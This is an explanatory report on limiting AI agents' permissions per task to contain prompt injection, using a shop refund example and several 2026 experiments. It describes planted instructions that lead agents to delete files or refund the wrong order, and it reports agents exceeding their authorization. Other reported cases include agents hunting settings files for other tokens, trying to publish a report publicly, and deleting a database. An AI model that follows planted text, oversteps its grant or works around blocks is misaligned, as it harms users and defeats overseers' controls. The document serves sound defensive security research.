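Narrow and broad permissions are hard to compare because a language model may choose different actions each time it runs. If an agent with a broad token deletes a file and an agent with a narrow token reads one, the difference could be due to the tokens or to chance. Hagverdiyev (2026) avoided this problem in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* by recording one request and sending it to the same service under four kinds of authorization.

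The experiment used 128 scenarios, divided equally among files, calendars, email and payments. Five small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, ran each scenario ten times on a local computer. Each run followed these steps:

1. The model received a task, such as summarizing report.txt, and a list of the available tools.
2. It fetched the material it needed, which contained a planted instruction, such as an order to delete the file.
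3. It chose its next request, and the test software saved the action, the resource and the other details.
4. The software sent that request under each kind of authorization, restoring the original files and data before each attempt.
5. If the service refused, the model had one chance to choose another step.

The four kinds of authorization were:

- a broad token that did not restrict actions or resources;
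- a scoped token that listed the actions and resources the task allowed;
- a sender-bound token, with the same limits, that worked only with the holder's private key;
- a scoped token whose limits Open Policy Agent checked outside the service.

Hagverdiyev counts the model as compromised if it requests a combination of action and resource that the task does not allow, and counts a harmful execution only if the service also carries out that request. For a saved request, authorization can change whether a harmful execution occurs but not whether the model counts as compromised.

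| Model | Valid requests | Outside the task | Harmful executions, broad token | Harmful executions, each scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the service carried out 1,649 of them with the broad token. The other 405 failed for reasons such as a calendar name that didn't exist, so they don't count as requests that the scoped tokens stopped.

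The broad token in this experiment had an expiry time and identified the task. It resembled the support role activated for ten minutes. The harmful requests succeeded because they arrived while the token was valid. Adding limits on actions and resources stopped all of them.

Limits on actions alone would not have been enough. In one scenario, the model was allowed to read inventory.csv but encountered a planted instruction to read payroll.csv. Both requests used the same action, as do refunds on orders 8812 and 9400, so the service had to check which file the task covered.

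The sender-bound token and Open Policy Agent contained no more harm than the ordinary scoped token because all three stopped all of it, so this result doesn't count against either one. A sender-bound token protects against theft, which this experiment didn't test because the rightful holder sent every request.

Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero. The more useful finding is that the models were misled just as often, but without causing the harm. The service also refused none of the 2,463 tool requests within the tasks. This doesn't show that task-scoped grants avoid under-grants in general, because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct limits for each scenario in advance. Real systems have to work out those limits, as Sharma and colleagues try to do from the user's words.

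### What happened after a refusal

After the scoped token blocked a request, the models continued safely in 1,766 of 2,054 cases, or 86%. The rate ranged from 54% for Mistral to 100% for Qwen3, and no model caused harm with its next request. A model that made no further tool call also counted as continuing safely, even if it gave up without answering the user. Hagverdiyev did not score the final answers, so the experiment shows how well scoped tokens contained harm but not how much useful work the agents completed.

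The delays were short. Across the five models, the median request took 2.00 to 2.10 milliseconds with the broad token, 1.85 to 2.03 with the scoped token and 1.31 to 1.76 with the sender-bound token. The stricter tokens look faster partly because a refused request takes less work than a completed one. Open Policy Agent took 14.41 to 24.42 milliseconds. These times come from one computer and exclude the time taken to issue the tokens.

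Hagverdiyev also tried six tasks from AgentDojo, three in banking and three involving calendars, with the smallest Llama model.

| Result | Broad permissions | Scoped permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Task completed during an attack | 5 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Task completed with no attack | 9 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Agent encountered the planted text | 15 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

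Attacks fell with no visible drop in completed tasks, but the model completed so few tasks that a modest drop would be hard to detect. In the refund task, the closest to Dana's, the agent never got far enough to encounter the planted text. The result agrees with the main experiment but adds little support for it.

### Whether stronger models still need limits

Hagverdiyev tried the main scenarios on two stronger commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. In the main phase, neither model chose an action outside its task in any valid decision recorded under attack (253 for Luna and 234 for Muse Spark). The permissions had nothing to block, so the test could not show whether they worked for these models.

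Stronger models still need limits. The attacks above were simple, often no more than a line claiming to be a system instruction. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) instead used carefully written attacks on four models, with 500 attempts per model in each of two modes. These attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when agents chose one step at a time, and 79.05% when they planned first. In the step-by-step mode, attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each succeeded more than 90% of the time.

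Newer models also go beyond what users authorize. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found this in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The lowest rate for any combination of model and agent software was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model exceeded its authorization in 18.9% of runs with a different company's agent software, so the risk doesn't depend on the model alone.

Some tests have applied task limits to more capable models. Shi and colleagues found that their generated policies reduced successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%, and AgentCap's checks stopped every attack on GPT-5.4 in its two benchmarks. Under Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 had no violations in three tasks each. With full access, GPT-5.5 went beyond its task in two of the three. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*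 (2026) cites a strict policy in the Open Agent Passport system that cut attackers' success from 74.6% to 0%. Limits outside the model seem to help with stronger models too, but none of these tests repeats Hagverdiyev's comparison of the same misled request under different permissions.

### When several agents share a task's permissions

Even a grant that fits the task can be too broad for each agent working on it. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested this with a team of four qwen3.5-flash agents that repaired small Python programs. One agent assigned the work, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. The researchers planted instructions in five places, including the project's documentation and the test output.

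| Permissions | Successful attacks | Completed repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Task's permissions, shared by every agent | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the attacks asked for ordinary steps, such as editing a project file. Limiting permissions to the task stopped some of these steps. But the agents shared those permissions, and the repair required editing code, so the agent that ran the tests could edit it too. If the test output contained a planted instruction to replace a security key in the code, that agent could follow it. With separate permissions for each agent, it could run tests but not change the code.

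The three attacks that still succeeded all used a file of project instructions that the software automatically loads for the agent. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence which permissions the coordinator requests for another agent, as long as the task as a whole allows those permissions. The average time more than doubled, partly because agents often repeated requests the system had refused. The study covers only five small repairs and one model, but the difference between 33 and 3 successful attacks is large.

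The shop could divide Dana's task the same way. One agent could read ticket 311, and another could make the refund and add the entry without seeing the customer's message. The line about order 9400 would then reach only an agent that could not make refunds. Dana's instruction contains everything needed for the refund and the entry, so the shop could even leave out the first agent.

Keeping the agent from reading the ticket would prevent the attack but might cause a different mistake. If a colleague had noted in the ticket that the customer had already received a voucher, the agent would still pay the 40 euros. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a year of agent deployments at one organization, in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information. Limiting what an agent can change is therefore safer than limiting what it can read, though anything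 it reads may also mislead it.

### Harm within a correct grant

Suppose the grant service works correctly and lets the agent only read order 8812, refund up to 40 euros on it once, and add an entry to ticket 311. The agent could still do some harm with these permissions.

The refund itself may be wrong. If Dana meant order 8821 but typed 8812, the payment would pass every check and go to the wrong customer. If she asked the agent to refund the damaged item, "up to 40 euros", planted text could lead it to pay the full 40 for an item that cost 15. If the permission weren't limited to one use, the agent could also pay twice. Hagverdiyev saw this in an early trial, where a duplicate payment went through because the permission specified the action and the resource but not how often the agent could act. A later trial added a limit on the number of uses, but no agent reached it, so the trial couldn't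 show whether the limit helped.

Private data can leave through a channel the task requires, such as a ticket the customer can read. Limiting the agent to one order doesn't prevent this. If order 8812 was a gift, a line in the ticket could lead the agent to add the recipient's new address to the ticket. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed read followed by an allowed write can move data in their system too. The shop could prevent this case by letting the agent fill in only the amount and order number in a fixed entry with no free text.

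An allowed action can also do more than its name suggests. For example, permission to run a project's tests is also permission to run any code the tests load. A check on the command cannot limit what that code does, so Bouras and colleagues recommend isolating the process that runs the tests.

Grants that are harmless individually can cause harm together. *AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack, in which individually legitimate operations combine to cross a protected boundary. For example, someone pretending to be a customer might ask a shop to change an account's email address on Monday, send a copy of an old receipt to the new address on Tuesday, and use the receipt to request a refund as store credit on Wednesday. Each task could receive exactly the permissions it needed. To notice the pattern, the shop would have to compare tasks that different employees may have started. A limit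 on running totals would catch many small refunds but not this sequence, which includes only one.

A system can even assemble a permission that nobody gave. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro describes a service that checks separately whether an approval is still active and whether it matches the current version of a record. In the shop, it might happen like this:

| Time | Event |
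|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dana approves a 40-euro refund on version 7 of order 8812. |
| 10:02 | A colleague records that the customer is keeping one item, which creates version 8. |
| 10:03 | The manager approves a 40-euro refund on version 8. |
| 10:04 | The manager notices the change and withdraws that approval. |
| 10:05 | The agent requests the refund. |

Dana's approval is still active, and the manager's approval matches the current version of the order, but neither approval passes both checks. If the service accepts one check from each, it pays the refund without an active approval for the current order. To prevent this, the service has to find a single approval that passes both.

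## Whether people and systems can keep up with per-task grants

If every refund needs its own grant, a desk that makes 2,000 refunds a day needs a person or an automated system to approve each one, and a grant service to issue and withdraw the permissions. If people approve requests without reading them, or an attacker takes over the grant service, narrow grants give much less protection.

### How many approvals a refund desk needs

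A refund like Dana's takes four calls: reading the order, making the refund, reading the ticket and adding an entry. If a person had to approve every call, the desk would produce 8,000 requests in a 480-minute day.

| Who approves | Every call | Once per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 employees, each for their own tasks | one every 3 minutes | one every 12 minutes |
| one supervisor for the whole desk | one every 3.6 seconds | one every 14.4 seconds |

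At 30 seconds per request, approving every call would take each employee 80 minutes a day, and the supervisor would not have time to open any tickets.

Coding agents need fewer approvals because most of their work happens in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can act without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the sandbox and needed approval. One person approving all 720 in a working day would get a request every 40 seconds.

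### How closely people read the requests

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. Such rates could be reasonable if almost every request were harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous one. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a number Dana's colleagues would reach in two and a half hours.

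Careful employees may do better than 13.6%, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk and Anthropic published the result while promoting an automatic reviewer. The decline during a session is more convincing, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Many users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, often one that allowed any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. Users seem to approve more automatically as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic research in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always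 let Codex start another copy of itself with its restrictions off.

Companies appear to be reducing human review too. JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?*, a July 2026 survey of 800 IT leaders in the United States and Britain, found that 25% of organizations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud, which sells identity software, describes the trend as only directional because the questions and the sample changed between surveys, so the current 25% is better evidence than the size of the fall. In a separate poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 36% of respondents said people approved most AI-generated actions in advance. This poll covered actions in general, so it can't confirm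 the trend, but it also suggests that most organizations don't have people approve most AI actions in advance.

### Rules, automatic reviewers and whole tasks

Per-task grants don't require a person to approve every call. The payment service can approve any refund that matches the task record, and a written rule works as well on the last request of the day as on the first. But people tend to write broad rules to avoid being interrupted for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends approving precise commands, because a rule that allows anything starting with "python" often removes the boundary it should protect. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. If Dana approved refunds for a session, she would also approve the refund on order 9400.

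A second model can review requests that no rule covers. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewing model approved all but seven of the 720 requests. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. At that rate, the desk's 8,000 calls would produce two or three questions a day, though Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox.

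These reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. An earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic says the reviewer usually recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A task-scoped grant avoids much of the guesswork because it specifies the order and the amount, which ordinary code can compare with the request.

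People seem to pay more attention when they approve a whole task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them probably reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they noticed a danger, but they are clearly reading the plans. Dana also approves a whole task when she gives her instruction. She sees the order number and the amount and decides once, before the agent opens ticket 311. If 1% of tasks later needed something the employee hadn't foreseen, the desk's 50 employees would together have 20 extra decisions a day.

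### When a grant is too small

Suppose the agent discovers that the customer also paid 5 euros for a return label. It requests a refund of 45 euros, and the payment service refuses because Dana's grant allows 40. The agent could respond in several ways:

| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Repeat the request | The service refuses again, because the limit hasn't changed. |
| Ask for a larger grant | Dana decides, and the customer waits. |
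| Take a detour | The agent adds a 5-euro voucher, or looks for another credential. |
| Give up | Dana finishes the refund by hand. |

An agent's workaround may be harmless, but it can also undo the protection. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. In another case Anthropic reported, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic reviewer stopped it. A narrow grant therefore contains an agent only if the agent can't reach a broader credential.

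Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is present, it ends the process instead. These limits make it harder for an agent to keep trying variations until one is allowed.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents turn to more powerful tools when ordinary ones fail. Each of their 544 simulated tasks offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while an untried ordinary tool remained. GPT-5.2 did this five times as its first choice, 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two. These results show that a company shouldn't leave a payment-database editor available to an agent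 that only needs the refund tool. Because the tests used temporary faults rather than refusals, they didn't measure how agents react when a grant is too small.

### Showing the agent how powerful its tools are

An agent might choose more modest tools if it could compare their power. That is part of elastic least privilege, the budget scheme that Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026. The agent can borrow permissions only within limits set by its owner, each loan expires, and the agent sees the price in advance. The price per minute is

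s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

where w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering) and h rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. With one of those three present, s is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

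In one example, an agent that has read public comments has to fix a program. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public project opens a way to send data out, so reading and writing together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then adds write access for another six. The rate for both rises to 14 because this is its second request. The total is 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

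These numbers come from a simulation with illustrative values, so they don't show that a real agent would pick the lower-cost plan. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this separately in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight models on Yang and colleagues' 544 tasks and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". The models could ignore the labels, and there was no budget. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the largest drop in early use of powerful tools when given labels alone.

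| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels halved early use of powerful tools but barely changed eventual use. The model tried more of the ordinary tools and then turned to a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Unrelated labels showing response times didn't reduce early use in any of the eight models, so the information about privilege did have an effect.

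Other models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks without labels or the instruction. Labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but can't replace it. Such a label also wouldn't protect order 9400, because the agent would use the same refund tool for both orders.

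### The grant service's standing power

Per-task grants move the standing power from the agent to the grant service. To give agents permission for one order at a time, the service must be able to issue permission for any order at any time. In the example shop, it could authorize 500,000 euros in refunds, the same amount the support role allowed the agent to refund.

The move is still worthwhile if the service is ordinary code that takes its terms from Dana and never reads ticket 311, because the customer's planted line then can't affect it. The service is also a single component to protect, while a company may have hundreds of agents. In their security analysis, Parkinson and colleagues assume that the component issuing credentials is trustworthy and exclude a compromised identity provider. Their guarantees also require that an agent have no way to act except through this component. They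 call this their most demanding assumption, and a forgotten token in a settings file would break it.

### Starting an agent without permissions

The agent has to prove who it is before the grant service gives it anything, so it must already have a credential. This is the bootstrap problem. If that starting credential also works at the payment service, the agent has a standing permission again.

The usual answer is to separate identity from authority. The starting credential identifies the agent to the grant service, and no other service accepts it. Something must still confirm the agent's identity when it starts. In Microsoft's flow for agents, the blueprint does this with its own credential, which then needs protection. A company can have its hosting platform confirm the identity of a program the platform has just started. Developers then don't have to store a key in the code, but the company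 has to trust the platform.

How much an attacker can gain from a stolen starting identity depends on who can create tasks. Suppose the agent has 42 open refunds of 40 euros each, as on the busy desk.

| What the thief controls | Most the thief could refund at that moment |
|---|---|
| Token for order 8812 | €40 |
| Agent's identity, if only employees can create tasks | €1,680 |
| Agent's identity, if the agent can create tasks | €500,000 |
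| Grant service | €500,000 |

If the agent can create its own tasks, the separation achieves little, because its identity is then worth as much as the support role.

### If the grant service fails or an attacker takes it over

If the grant service goes down, no new tasks can start. At 2,000 tasks a day, a half-hour outage would hold up about 125 refunds. Tokens that the payment service can verify by itself would keep working until they expired, but if the design requires a check with the grant service on every call, calls would start failing immediately.

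If the grant service goes down, the shop could let the agent fall back on the support role, but that would give an attacker a reason to cause an outage. Having employees make the 125 refunds by hand, two or three each, would be safer. The shop can also run a second copy of the service. Companies already depend on a central login service in a similar way, but the grant service adds another component that can fail.

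A takeover of the grant service is worse than an outage because the attacker's grants would look genuine. The payment service can limit the damage by checking the price paid for each order and the daily total, using checks that the grant service can't change. It could also require Dana's signature on the instruction, as PAuth does, so that an attacker who controlled the grant service still couldn't invent a task. Parkinson and colleagues suggest mathematically proving the properties of the component that issues grants, since that component would be small and precisely specified, but nobody has yet built the version they propose.

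### Taking a permission back

An administrator who discovers that an agent is following planted instructions will want to stop it mid-task, but a token that works until it expires would let the agent continue. Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are triggering a rethink of enterprise identity* therefore recommends continuous evaluation, in which the service requires a valid token and also checks current facts, such as whether the account is still active.

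One way to supply those facts is a shared signal, a message the identity service sends to other services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation finalized a standard for such messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, in August 2025. For example, an administrator might suspend the agent at 10:05 when its token doesn't expire until 11:00.

| What the payment service does | How long the agent can keep making refunds |
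|---|---|
| Accepts the token until it expires | 55 minutes |
| Reuses each earlier decision for up to 60 seconds | up to 1 minute |
| Acts on a signal that takes 5 seconds to arrive | 5 seconds |
| Waits for a signal that never arrives | 55 minutes |
| Checks the agent's status on every request | only requests already in progress |

Short expiry times are still useful alongside signals because they limit the damage when a message gets lost. But even a five-second delay is too long for some actions. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the database with a single request. For actions that can't be undone, Parkinson and colleagues recommend requiring approval for each use or forbidding them.

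### Knowing when the task has ended

As in Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO, something outside the model has to confirm that a task has finished. For Dana's refund, the payment service can confirm the payment and the ticket system can confirm the entry. The grant service can end the task once it has both confirmations, and the 10:10 expiry applies if either is missing.

Many tasks have no event that marks their end. If Dana asks an agent to watch for late deliveries, only she can decide when to stop. The shop could give that task a one-day grant and ask her each morning whether to renew it. A shorter grant would interrupt the work more often, and in Santos-Grueiro's tests, permissions that ended early left some tasks unfinished. A grant with no expiry could stay active after everyone has forgotten about it. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged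 automation*, written by a JumpCloud manager, recommends giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, and testing in advance that someone can suspend it.

An agent can still have data in its context after its permission to read that data ends. After the refund, the customer's address from order 8812 may still be in the text that the model receives for its next task, and the agent could copy it into another customer's ticket. In the elastic design, a session that has read private data therefore stays restricted until the system discards the agent's context, even if the read permission has already expired. The refund desk can begin each task with an empty context, but an agent that needs to remember earlier work can't, so its restrictions build up and eventually block legitimate tasks unless a person approves an exception.
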